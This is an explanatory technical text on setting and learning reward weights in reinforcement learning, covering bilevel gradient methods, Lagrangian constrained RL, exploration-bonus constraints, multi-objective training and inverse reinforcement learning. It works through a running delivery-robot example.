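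The main test was cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The helpful hint adds 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the pole's lean, and the harmful one subtracts 0.1 for the same push. The weights started at 1, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

When the agent had two possible actions, all the methods that used the helpful hint came close to 200 steps, compared with 170 for PPO without it. Simply adding the hint worked about as well as learning its weight. In the version where the agent can vary its force, the one-step method raised the average weight to 1.5, and the method with the running record raised it to 1.8.

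Simply adding the harmful hint kept the agent's performance low throughout training. BiPaRS made the weights negative, which turned the penalty for correct pushes into a reward. With variable force, two versions reached about 180 steps, and the one that feeds the weight to the policy reached 130. A new policy trained from scratch with the learned weights did better than PPO without any hint, so the weights were useful in themselves, not only through how they changed during the first run.

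These two tests are easier than they seem because the harmful hint is exactly the helpful one with its sign reversed, so one negative weight corrects it in every state. When Hu and colleagues checked this by replacing the function z with a single number, the agent learned faster and performed better than with any of the three versions of BiPaRS. Learning a weight for every state adds many parameters without any benefit when the hint is uniformly good or bad.

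They then mixed the two, with a helpful hint when the pole leaned right and a harmful one when it leaned left. A single weight can't correct for both cases, and it did worse than before, while the state-dependent weights did best. With random hints between −1 and 1, BiPaRS reached about 150 steps with two actions, and its best version reached about 170 with variable force. Both results beat simply adding the hints, but the first is below the 170 that PPO achieves without them. BiPaRS would have done better to ignore the useless hints, but it didn't fully learn to do so.

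A designer can start with one weight per term and let a weight vary with the state only if there is reason to think the term is misleading in particular states.

### Implicit gradients in practice

Gupta and colleagues' method, BARFI, uses the implicit gradient. It learns weights for the task's reward and the designer's hint, plus an additional reward, and all three can vary with the state. It can also learn the discount factor used in training, with a penalty for high values. The penalty favours rewards that are easy to learn from, because with a low discount factor a policy can do well only if the reward shows immediately which actions are good.

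BARFI changes the reward without waiting for the policy to converge each time. It typically makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes, collects a few new episodes, adjusts the reward using five terms of the series, and continues from the current policy. This assumes that small changes in the reward change the best policy only slightly. Gupta and colleagues note that the error can be bounded in theory if the policy stays close enough to its optimum.

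They compared BARFI with adding the hint to the reward and with adding a potential-based version of the hint. The CartPole scores in the table are steps out of 500, and the MountainCar scores are the share of episodes in which an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill.

| Task and hint | BARFI | Hint added directly | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, copy a good controller | 487 | 499 | 9 |
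| CartPole, do the opposite | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| MountainCar, push in the direction of travel | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, go fast | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI is the only method that did well in all four rows, and it lost very little performance where the hint was already good. The hint in the second row is again a good hint reversed. The potential-based results are a poor test of potential-based shaping in general, because three of the hints depend on the action and Gupta and colleagues turned them into potentials without the correction that such potentials need. Without it, a discount factor below 1 turns a constant bonus for good actions into a small penalty, which explains why the good hint failed and the bad one succeeded.

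The grid test is more revealing, because its hint is a mistake a designer could plausibly make. The agent earns 100 for reaching a goal in the corner, and the designer adds 50 for passing through the centre on the way. An agent trained on the sum circles the centre and never finishes. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre, and its agent reached the goal. In another version, the hint was misleading near the start and useful near the goal, and BARFI learned to cancel only the misleading part.

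The test closest to ordinary weight tuning used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose reward is forward movement minus a penalty for the force it applies. With the standard penalty, the runner learned to run under every method. When Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the penalty, it made progress only under BARFI and a variant of BARFI. The variant differentiates through every stored policy update, so its memory use and computing time grew with the number of updates, while BARFI's memory use did not.

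All of these policies were small. Most were linear functions of fixed features, and the runner's was a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. BARFI also has its own settings, including three step sizes, the number of inner updates, the number of series terms and the strength of each penalty. Finding good values and running all the experiments took the equivalent of 15 to 16 years of computing on a single processor thread. A designer who uses such a method has to choose algorithm settings instead of reward weights, which is worthwhile only if the same settings work on many tasks.

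### Restarting from new weights

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the starting weights are the main weakness of gradient methods. The researchers made cartpole harder by requiring the agent to balance the pole for 100 steps while moving right. The reward had four terms, one of which penalised the agent for doing what a good balancing controller would do. Over ten runs, implicit gradients reached a success rate of 30%. When the researchers reset the network that produces the weights after every five gradient updates, success rose to 50%, which roughly matched the best fixed weights from a grid search.

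The delivery robot shows why resets help. From w = 0.5, following the gradient takes thousands of updates, but a random draw between 0 and 0.5 has a 40% chance of landing below 0.2, where the robot moves. To see whether real tasks have similar flat areas, Xie and colleagues trained about 100 policies for a simulated two-legged walker, each with different weights, and plotted their success rates. The surface had many separate peaks.

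The full method, MORSE, adds three rules to the gradient updates. When success has stopped improving, the program jumps to new reward weights with a probability equal to the current failure rate, so it rarely abandons a policy that works. It chooses the new weights from a random sample, favouring those unlike any it has tried. It measures this difference by training a neural network to copy the output of a fixed random network on the weights already tried, so a large copying error indicates unfamiliar weights. After a jump, the program resets most of the policy, because a policy that has settled into one behaviour explores too little to discover another.

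Xie and colleagues first tested the jumping rules without reinforcement learning. They generated 30 artificial functions of two weights, with scores from 0 to 1, and gave each method 100 steps to find the highest point.

| Method | Few sharp spikes | Smooth, several peaks | Random network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.200 | 0.832 | 0.945 | 0.659 |
| Jumps to random weights | 0.701 | 0.872 | 0.946 | 0.840 |
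| Jumps to unfamiliar weights (MORSE) | 0.873 | 0.799 | 0.946 | 0.873 |

Almost all the benefit of jumping comes from the functions with sharp spikes, where most of the surface has no useful slope. The difference between unfamiliar and random weights, 0.873 against 0.840, is much less certain. MORSE did better on the spiky functions and worse on the smooth ones, and the scores varied widely between runs. Jumping at fixed intervals regardless of the score averaged only 0.496, because it kept discarding good weights.

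The main experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, including running, flying a quadcopter, walking on four legs and lifting a cube with an arm. Each task had two to nine reward terms. Over eight seeds per task, MORSE beat gradients alone and came close to policies trained with expert-tuned weights. On three of the tasks, widening the range of each weight from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] made gradients alone perform much worse, while MORSE performed about the same. Removing the gradient updates and keeping the jumps also made MORSE worse, so the gradients did contribute to its performance.

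The comparison with expert weights is flawed because the task measure already contained information about what a well-tuned robot can do. A robot succeeds only if it reaches its goal while keeping quantities such as its control effort within certain limits, and Xie and colleagues took these limits from a policy trained on the expert weights. For three of the tasks, they chose the criteria so that this policy would succeed more than 90% of the time. A designer has no such policy for a new task, and may guess limits that are too loose to exclude bad behaviour or too tight for any policy to meet. MORSE recovered weights that satisfy a well-chosen measure, which is useful, but the experiment didn't test whether a designer can choose the measure without tuning the weights first.

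Xie and colleagues also compared the implicit gradient with a gradient through individual updates, in the style of Hu and colleagues. The two performed about equally well on three running and hopping tasks without jumps. Both probably got stuck near poor starting weights, and if so, the choice of starting weights matters more than the choice of gradient. They advise letting the policy settle before each change to the weights, changing the weights slowly, and skipping an update if the series for the inverse starts to diverge.

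### What the convergence results cover

Sorg and colleagues proved that their method for planning agents converges with probability 1 if the outer step sizes shrink towards zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The reward parameters then settle at stable points of an approximate gradient. These are typically local optima, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the best reward. It also requires a finite number of states, actions and observations, and a fixed model. The agent's long-run behaviour under any given reward must not depend on where it starts, and the agent must never land on a point where its choice of action isn't differentiable. Their experiments violated some of these conditions by using constant step sizes and often learning the model during the run.

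The theorem works because a planning agent's behaviour is a fixed function of its reward. A learning agent can arrive at different policies from the same reward, depending on its starting network and the episodes it sees. Hu and colleagues prove a formula for the outer gradient, assuming that the policy changes smoothly with the reward weights, but they don't prove that following the gradient converges. Gupta and colleagues assume that the inner loop converges, and credit concurrent work by Chakraborty and colleagues with analysing convergence rates for two-level methods.

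Deep policies break the assumptions behind the implicit gradient in several ways. Training stops after a set number of updates, usually before the slope reaches zero. The Hessian also usually has no inverse. If the delivery robot also had an adjustable θ_C, adding the same number to all three parameters would leave its behaviour unchanged, so the objective would be flat in that direction. Neural networks have many such directions. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. These units also have a kink at zero, where the second derivative doesn't exist.

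A penalty on large parameters removes the flat directions near a peak, but several peaks can remain. A small change in the reward can then make the current peak disappear, and the policy jumps to another. The gradient describes only how the current peak moves, so it doesn't capture these jumps.

Without a theorem, a designer can check learned weights by freezing them and training new policies from scratch. Xie and colleagues did this for the quadcopter. They ran MORSE eight times in a simple simulation, then used each resulting set of weights to train new policies in a harder simulation that also varied the aircraft's mass and starting position. With four seeds per set, the results were comparable to those from the expert weights.

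## Replacing fixed weights with constraints or a set of trade-offs

Search and gradient methods can tune an energy weight only if the task measure already specifies how much energy use matters relative to other goals. A designer may not know this but still know a limit, for example that the delivery robot's battery allows an average of 8 units of energy per trip. Constrained reinforcement learning uses that limit to find the weight during training. Multi-objective methods train policies for many weights and let someone choose among them.

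### From a limit to a weight

The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b,

where J is the average return on the main objective, C is the average cost and b is the limit. For the robot, J is the success rate, C is the energy per trip and b is 8.

Behaviour A uses 10 units, which breaks the limit, while B uses 4 but succeeds less often than the limit allows. The robot can do better by choosing between them at random before each trip. If it picks A with probability p and B otherwise, it uses 10p + 4(1 − p) units on average, which equals 8 when p is two thirds. Its success rate is then ⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 80% = 90%.

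To find this mix by training, a program combines the objective and the limit in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(C(π) − b).

The number λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ is fixed, the part λb is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary training on success minus λ times energy. The multiplier is therefore the old energy weight w. The limit matters only when the program changes it, after each round of training:

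λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − b)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the robot uses more than 8 units and falls while it uses less.

A is the best behaviour for λ below 0.025 and B for λ just above it, so the mix can be optimal only at exactly 0.025. This value is also the gain in the best success rate from raising the limit by one unit. Raising it from 8 to 9 units would increase the rate from 90% to 92.5%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". Every limit between 4 and 10 gives the same multiplier but a different mix. At a limit of 5, for example, the robot uses A on one trip in six.

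### Why the multiplier keeps moving

Suppose the robot fully learns the best behaviour for each new multiplier, and η is 0.002. λ starts at zero and rises by 0.004 per round while the robot uses A.

| Round | λ | Behaviour | Energy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.024 | A | 10 | +0.004 |
| 8 | 0.028 | B | 4 | −0.008 |
| 9 | 0.020 | A | 10 | +0.004 |
| 10 | 0.024 | A | 10 | +0.004 |
| 11 | 0.028 | B | 4 | −0.008 |

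From round 8, the robot repeats the sequence B, A, A. Over each cycle it averages 8 units and 90% success, which is the best possible result, but neither policy achieves this alone. If training stops after round 10, the designer gets A, which uses 10 units on every trip. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.025, but the behaviour still jumps whenever λ crosses that value. Fixing λ at 0.025 doesn't help, because A, B and every mix of the two then have equal returns, so training doesn't favour the right mix.

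*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a small patrol task. From a base, an agent can go to either of two sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Flipping a coin at every step solves the task, but the agent can't learn to do this from any fixed weights. If time at the base counts 1 and time at both sites counts less, the agent returns to the base every second step. If one site counts more than everything else, the agent stays there forever. If all three count 1, every policy earns the same reward.

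Real learners also react late to changes in the multiplier. In one patrol experiment, the policy switched about 8,000 episodes after the multiplier passed the switching point, and the multiplier kept growing in the meantime. A longer delay means the agent breaks the limit for longer before correcting itself.

One remedy is to save the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each use, though storing thousands of neural networks is rarely practical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy the multipliers as an extra input and train it for many values of them. The program then keeps updating the multipliers after training, so a delivery robot would keep alternating between A and B as it worked, with λ recording how much energy it had overspent.

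They prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability 1, and that the loss on the main objective is at most proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that the trained policy is optimal for every multiplier and that some policy meets all the limits with a margin. In a larger patrol task, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different areas, and all 100 test runs met these requirements.

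### Damping the updates

Another remedy makes the weight respond to the current excess as well as to past ones. The program trains with the weight

λ + ρ·(C − b),

where ρ is a positive constant. Suppose λ is 0.025 and ρ is 0.01. If the robot's current mix uses 9 units, the weight becomes 0.035, which favours B and pulls the average down. If the mix uses 7 units, the weight becomes 0.015, which favours A. Provided the policy changes gradually and can represent a mix, it can now settle at 8 units. The same formula results from adding a quadratic penalty on the excess to L, a technique called the augmented Lagrangian. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing for constraints over fixed penalties, point out the equivalence.

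Thermostats and cruise control use this kind of correction. The plain multiplier adds up past errors, the ρ term responds to the present one, and a third term can respond to how fast the error is changing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced this three-part version in 2020 as PID Lagrangian methods. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that also estimates and cancels outside disturbances. In form, the plain and PID updates are special cases of this method. It reduced oscillation in simulation, but the paper leaves tests on real robots to future work.

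Limits that apply in every state are harder to enforce, because each state needs its own multiplier and a neural network has to supply them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a network can worsen oscillation, partly because it generalises from hazards to nearby safe states and penalises those too. Its method adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise the network's training.

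All of these remedies introduce new settings, such as ρ, that somebody must choose.

### A behaviour that no weight selects

Suppose the robot can also learn behaviour D, which delivers 85% of parcels with 8 units of energy. Its return is 0.85 − 8w. This is higher than A's only when w is above 0.05, and higher than B's only when w is below 0.0125. No weight satisfies both conditions, so training on a weighted sum never leads to D, and neither does using a plain multiplier.

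If the limit applies to the average over many trips, the mix of A and B is better than D, because it also uses 8 units on average but delivers 90%, five percentage points more. A company with a fleet could get the same result by running two thirds of its robots on A and the rest on B.

Mixing fails when the limit applies to every trip. If the battery holds exactly 8 units, a robot using A runs out on the way. D is then the best behaviour available, but a designer who tried every possible weight would still end up with B, which scores five points lower on success. Mixing also fails if the robot has to behave predictably, for example because it shares the pavement with people.

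Penalizing only the energy used above a limit can make D the best option. If the robot loses c points for each unit above 8, then A earns 0.95 − 2c, B earns 0.80 and D earns 0.85, so D is best for any c above 0.05. The robot has to observe the total energy it has used so far, since the penalty depends on it. Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed weights on the whole cost, but they exempt penalties of this kind. In a one-variable example they give, every fixed weight leads to one of two extreme solutions, while damped multiplier updates found the correct solution in between at all eight limits tested.

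### What duality guarantees

Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ. The second part of L is zero or positive for any policy that meets the limit, so g(λ) is at least the best success rate the limit allows. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes g(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best allowed success rate.

For the original three behaviours, L is 0.95 − 2λ for A, 0.80 + 4λ for B, and 8λ for C. The maximum of these three values is smallest at λ = 0.025, where it equals 0.90. The best mix also scores 0.90, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to commit to one behaviour, its best score would be B's 0.80, and the gap would be 10 points. With D available, its best score would be 0.85, and the gap would be 5 points.

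Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero whenever rewards are bounded and some policy meets all the limits with room to spare. Their proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Any weighted average of two such descriptions describes another policy, whose returns are the same weighted average of the original two policies' returns. The set of achievable trade-offs is therefore convex, and every point on its edge is best for some weights.

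The theorem concerns the best achievable value, so it does not guarantee that the right weight is enough. At λ = 0.025 the value is right, but the equally good policies include A, which breaks the limit.

The theorem also covers policies of every possible form. For a neural network that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times ε/(1 − γ), so the bound is much looser when the discount factor γ is close to 1. They add that common policy networks output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a single bell curve over actions. Such a network can't represent "fast with probability two thirds, otherwise gentle" and would have to choose something in between, which might resemble D.

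The result also depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers constraints that must hold in the worst of several possible environments, and gives an example where the duality gap is above zero. The gap in that example is zero when the environment is known.

### Reward constrained policy optimization

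*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) made the multiplier λ work with ordinary deep learning algorithms. These algorithms rely on a critic, a learned prediction of future reward, which can't directly predict some costs, such as average torque over an episode. RCPO trains the critic and the policy on the reward minus λ times each step's cost, discounted as usual, but updates λ using the true, undiscounted measurement. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest.

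A multiplier that starts at zero and rises slowly also gives the delivery robot time to discover A, but only until λ passes 0.005. After that, the robot's clumsy first attempts no longer score higher than standing still. At the step size in the table above, the robot would have only two rounds to discover A.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the limit, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. This assumption is plausible for a torque limit, since a policy can always reduce torque until it reaches zero. Without the assumption, RCPO may converge to a policy that breaks the limit. Proofs of this kind also assume that the trained policy changes smoothly with λ, which rules out jumps like the one from A to B.

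"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tests RCPO with PPO on six simulated robots whose average torque had to stay below 25% of the maximum. Each table cell gives torque, then reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
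| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The fixed weight was too weak for Swimmer and Humanoid, and so strong for HalfCheetah that the robot earned no reward. With the same settings for all six robots, RCPO finished slightly above the 25% limit on three and at or below it on the others. It clearly failed on Walker, where it earned less than a fifth of the reward earned without a penalty, even though the robot already met the limit without one and the right multiplier was therefore zero. The multiplier may have risen while early policies used too much torque, pushing the robot into a poor gait that it never left.

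### Exploration bonuses and EIPO

A constraint can also control a reward term that exists only to help learning. An exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps when the task's own reward is rare. Random network distillation (RND), a widely used bonus, detects unfamiliar states with the same copying error that MORSE uses to find unfamiliar reward weights.

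The usual training reward is r_E + λ·r_I, where r_E is the task reward, r_I is the bonus and λ is a fixed weight. The bonus doesn't have the potential-based form, so it can change which policy is best. For example, a delivery robot that earns a large enough bonus for visiting new streets will keep exploring instead of delivering its parcel.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, require that the bonus cost no task reward. Their method, EIPO, trains two policies. The task policy learns from r_E alone, and the mixed policy learns from both rewards. The constraint is that the mixed policy must earn as much task reward as the best possible task policy. Adding it with a multiplier α gives the mixed policy the reward

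(1 + α)·r_E + r_I,

so a larger α makes the task count for more against the bonus. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The task policy gathers episodes, and the program uses them to improve the mixed policy.
2. When the mixed policy stops improving, the program updates α ← α − β·(task reward of the mixed policy − task reward of the task policy), where β is a step size.
3. The mixed policy gathers episodes, and the program uses them to improve the task policy. The task policy can thereby learn from discoveries it would not have made itself.
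4. When this stops helping, the program returns to step 1.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.005, and the mixed policy delivers 60% of parcels while the task policy delivers 80%. The difference is −0.2, so α rises by 0.005 × 0.2, to 0.501. If the mixed policy delivered more, α would fall and the bonus would have more influence.

EIPO doesn't know the best possible task reward, so it uses the current task policy's reward instead. If both policies are stuck at zero task reward, the constraint is satisfied but doesn't help. Each policy also learns from episodes that the other gathered. EIPO corrects for this with probability ratios, as LIRPG does, but keeps each ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, so the correction is accurate only while the policies are similar. The policies also share most of one neural network to save memory. Improving one could therefore damage the other, so EIPO trains both at every stage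 to prevent this.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another, averaged over games. RND with a fixed weight beat training without a bonus 49% of the time, so on average the bonus didn't help. EIPO beat training without a bonus 65% of the time, and beat a version that gradually reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule 59% of the time. In most games α rose during training, as the agent turned from exploring to collecting reward, but in Carnival α fell near the end and the score jumped.

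On the games where RND helps, EIPO scored about the same on average as RND with normalised task rewards (436 against 427, with very wide error ranges), so its advantage comes mainly from avoiding harm on other games. A method that only kept the two policies similar, without the constraint, did no better than normalised RND when each was compared with training without a bonus. This suggests that the constraint itself matters. The gains were less consistent with another bonus, ICM. Chen and colleagues suspect that either ICM is a weaker bonus or the settings suit only RND.

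### Constraints for hand-written hints

EIPO's baseline is too easy to match when a policy learns almost nothing from the task reward alone, as in many robot tasks. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) therefore uses a policy trained only on the designer's hints as the baseline. Its method, HEPO, maximises task reward plus hints while requiring the policy to earn at least as much task reward as the hints-only policy. Each policy gathers half the episodes and learns from all of them, so HEPO doesn't need EIPO's alternating stages.

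On 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered hints, EIPO beat training on the task reward alone but not training on the hints alone. HEPO beat the hints-only policy 62% of the time. A potential-based version of the hints did no better than the task reward alone, but it used each hint's value directly as the potential, and a different potential might have done better.

The researchers then asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Six students refined their rewards with HEPO and six with PPO, and the researchers trained both algorithms on all twelve final rewards. HEPO did clearly better on nine. On a scale where 1 is the performance of PPO with the benchmark's expert reward, the typical score on the students' rewards was 0.94 for HEPO and 0.44 for PPO. Some students had used the expert's terms with different weights, and two had given the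 distance term the wrong sign, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet.

HEPO needs a task reward that measures success correctly, and it has no proof of convergence to the best policy. The evidence from non-experts covers only one task. Still, HEPO addresses the common situation in which the designer can recognise success but has little idea how to weight the hints.

### Training for many weights at once

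Some designers can't set a limit or a weight before seeing what is possible. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the reward terms separate and looks for a set of trade-offs. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. Among the robot's single behaviours, A, B, C and D are all on the front. If mixing is allowed, D is no longer on the front, because the mix of A and B delivers more for the same energy.

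Training a separate policy for each choice of weights takes many runs. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* used 640 for three objectives. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one policy that takes the weights as an extra input. Their method stores each step the agent takes, then adds k copies of it, each with randomly chosen weights and a recalculated reward. The agent can learn about many rewards from the same step because the result of an action doesn't depend on the weights. A user can then change the weights without retraining.

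One test used a particle that must reach a point on a line, with one term for time and one for fuel. As the weight on time rose, the particle arrived sooner and burnt more fuel, close to the theoretical optimum. The best way to save fuel is to accelerate hard, coast and then brake, but the trained policy accelerated more gently instead. When only fuel counted, the particle drifted slowly instead of staying still. Performance varied a lot with k, and two extra copies per step worked best.

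For the delivery robot, such a policy would offer a choice of A, B and C. Someone must still decide whether 15 points of success are worth 6 units of energy, but they can now see those numbers when deciding. The policy would not offer D because it trains only on weighted sums. Training with a series of limits can find D if the method penalises only the amount over each limit.

The two approaches can be combined. The patrol policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also takes the weights as an input, and the multiplier updates then determine those weights from limits the user can set after training.

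### When to use a limit, and when limits conflict

A limit is easier to state than a weight when the limit comes from outside the learning problem, such as a battery's capacity, a motor's safe torque or a legal noise level. It is in the same units as the quantity it limits, and it keeps its meaning when the robot's other behaviours change. If B becomes impossible, the robot stands still with a weight of 0.15, but with a limit of 8 units it chooses A on four trips out of five.

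Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the difference in tuning effort with a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for updating a multiplier, 15 came that close. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but a wide range of step sizes works, while the right weight may be a single number.

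A weight works better than a limit when the designer knows the exchange rate between two objectives, such as the price of electricity against the fee for a delivery. A limit of 8 units gives the robot no reason to use less energy than that, even when doing so would barely affect its deliveries. It also treats 7.9 units as fine and 8.1 as unacceptable, though people's preferences rarely have such a sharp cutoff.

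A limit can also be achievable but too tight. With at most 3 units per trip, the best mix is B on three trips out of four and C on the fourth, for a success rate of 60%. The multiplier is then 0.2, so one more unit of energy per trip would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. A designer who looks at the multiplier can see how much the limit lowers success and may decide to relax it.

If the designer also demands 70% success, no policy can meet both limits. The two multipliers then grow without bound, and any other objective loses its influence. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for such growth as a sign that a limit can't be met. Capping the multipliers stops the growth but turns the limits back into penalties with fixed weights.

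Without a cap, the compromise depends on the units, so the designer's choice of unit acts as a weight. If both multipliers use the same step size and the program records success as a fraction, the robot averages about 60% success and 3.0 units of energy. If the program records success as a percentage, the same limits lead to about 70% success and 3.5 units of energy.

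## Learning weights from human choices and demonstrations

For some tasks, nobody can write down numbers that capture good behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example. They could drive competently but doubted they could say exactly how to weigh a safe following distance against speed, distance from pedestrians and the number of lane changes. People who can't state such weights can often demonstrate good driving, or watch two drives and pick the better one. A program can infer the weights from their choices if it assumes something about how people choose.

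### Two answers and a new behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot's owner doesn't know what a unit of energy is worth, but prefers B to A and B to C. If the owner ranks behaviours by success minus w times energy and never makes mistakes, these two preferences imply that w is between 0.025 and 0.2. For now, the designer can use any weight in that range.

A software update then lets the robot learn behaviour E, which delivers 90% of parcels with 6 units of energy.

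| Behaviour | Success | Energy | Return at w = 0.03 | Return at w = 0.05 | Return at w = 0.1 | Return at w = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| B | 80% | 4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 90% | 6 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.24 |

E beats B when 0.90 − 6w is greater than 0.80 − 4w. Within the owner's range, E is therefore best when the weight is below 0.05 and B is best when it is above, and the two answers are consistent with both possibilities. If the program treats every weight from 0.025 to 0.2 as equally likely, the chance that E is best is one in seven. If it treats each doubling of the weight (0.025 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 0.2) as equally likely, the chance is one in three. The owner has said nothing that favours either assumption.

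Asking the owner to choose between B and E would settle the matter, while asking about A and E would add no information because E is better at every remaining weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this idea to robots whose weights on some terms are still poorly determined after learning from people. The robot detects those terms from statistical patterns in the teaching data and asks about them.

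### Inferring weights from an expert's actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the expert takes the best action in every state, and described all the rewards that would make those actions the best.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let V(s) be the return the expert can expect from state s. The expert's action a\* is best if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action a leads to:

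Σ P(s′|s, a\*)·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′),

where the sums run over the possible next states s′. If the reward is a weighted sum of terms, V is the same weighted sum of the expert's discounted totals for each term. Every condition is then a linear inequality in the weights, and standard software can find weights that satisfy all of them.

Weights of zero always satisfy these conditions, since every behaviour is equally good when nothing earns a reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the wider problem, that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among them, which favours rewards under which departing from the expert's actions earns much less.

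Suppose that, before E exists, the owner steers the robot by remote control and always drives like B. With the weight on deliveries fixed at 1, maximizing B's lead over its closest rival gives w = 0.095, where B beats both A and C by 0.42. The method in course slides from Brown University (2024) instead maximizes the sum of the leads over all the alternatives, which would give w = 0.2, the top of the range. The owner's driving gives no reason to prefer either weight.

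The inference also depends on what else the expert could have done. If the owner knew how to drive like E and still chose B, then w is above 0.05. That conclusion doesn't follow if E wasn't possible. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists this need for complete information about the available options as a limitation of learning from observed choices.

### Matching an expert without finding the weights

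Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem of choosing among weights by aiming only to perform as well as the expert. They assumed that the expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known terms, but not necessarily succeeding. If a policy's average discounted total for each term matches the expert's, its return also matches, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm looks for such a policy:

1. Start with any policy and record its totals.
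2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin, with a cap on the overall size of the weights.
3. If the margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a policy on those weights, record its totals and return to step 2.

Suppose the owner drives like B and the program starts from C. B delivers more than C and uses more energy, so the weights that most favour B over C reward both delivering more and using more energy. Training on these weights leads to A. The next weights have to favour B over both A and C, which gives w = 0.095, and training on them leads to B. The margin is now zero, so the program stops. In general, there may be no single policy from the run that matches the expert, but a random mix of the policies will come close.

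Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that the final policy's return is within ε of the expert's with probability 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of terms, each between 0 and 1 at every step. With eight terms, a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, this comes to about 9,200 demonstrations. That number is enough in the worst case, and easier tasks may need far fewer. If the known terms can't express the expert's reward exactly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

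Abbeel and Ng write that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". This error is harmless until the options change. If the owner's true weight is 0.03, a robot that keeps matching the owner's totals stays with B, even though the owner would prefer E.

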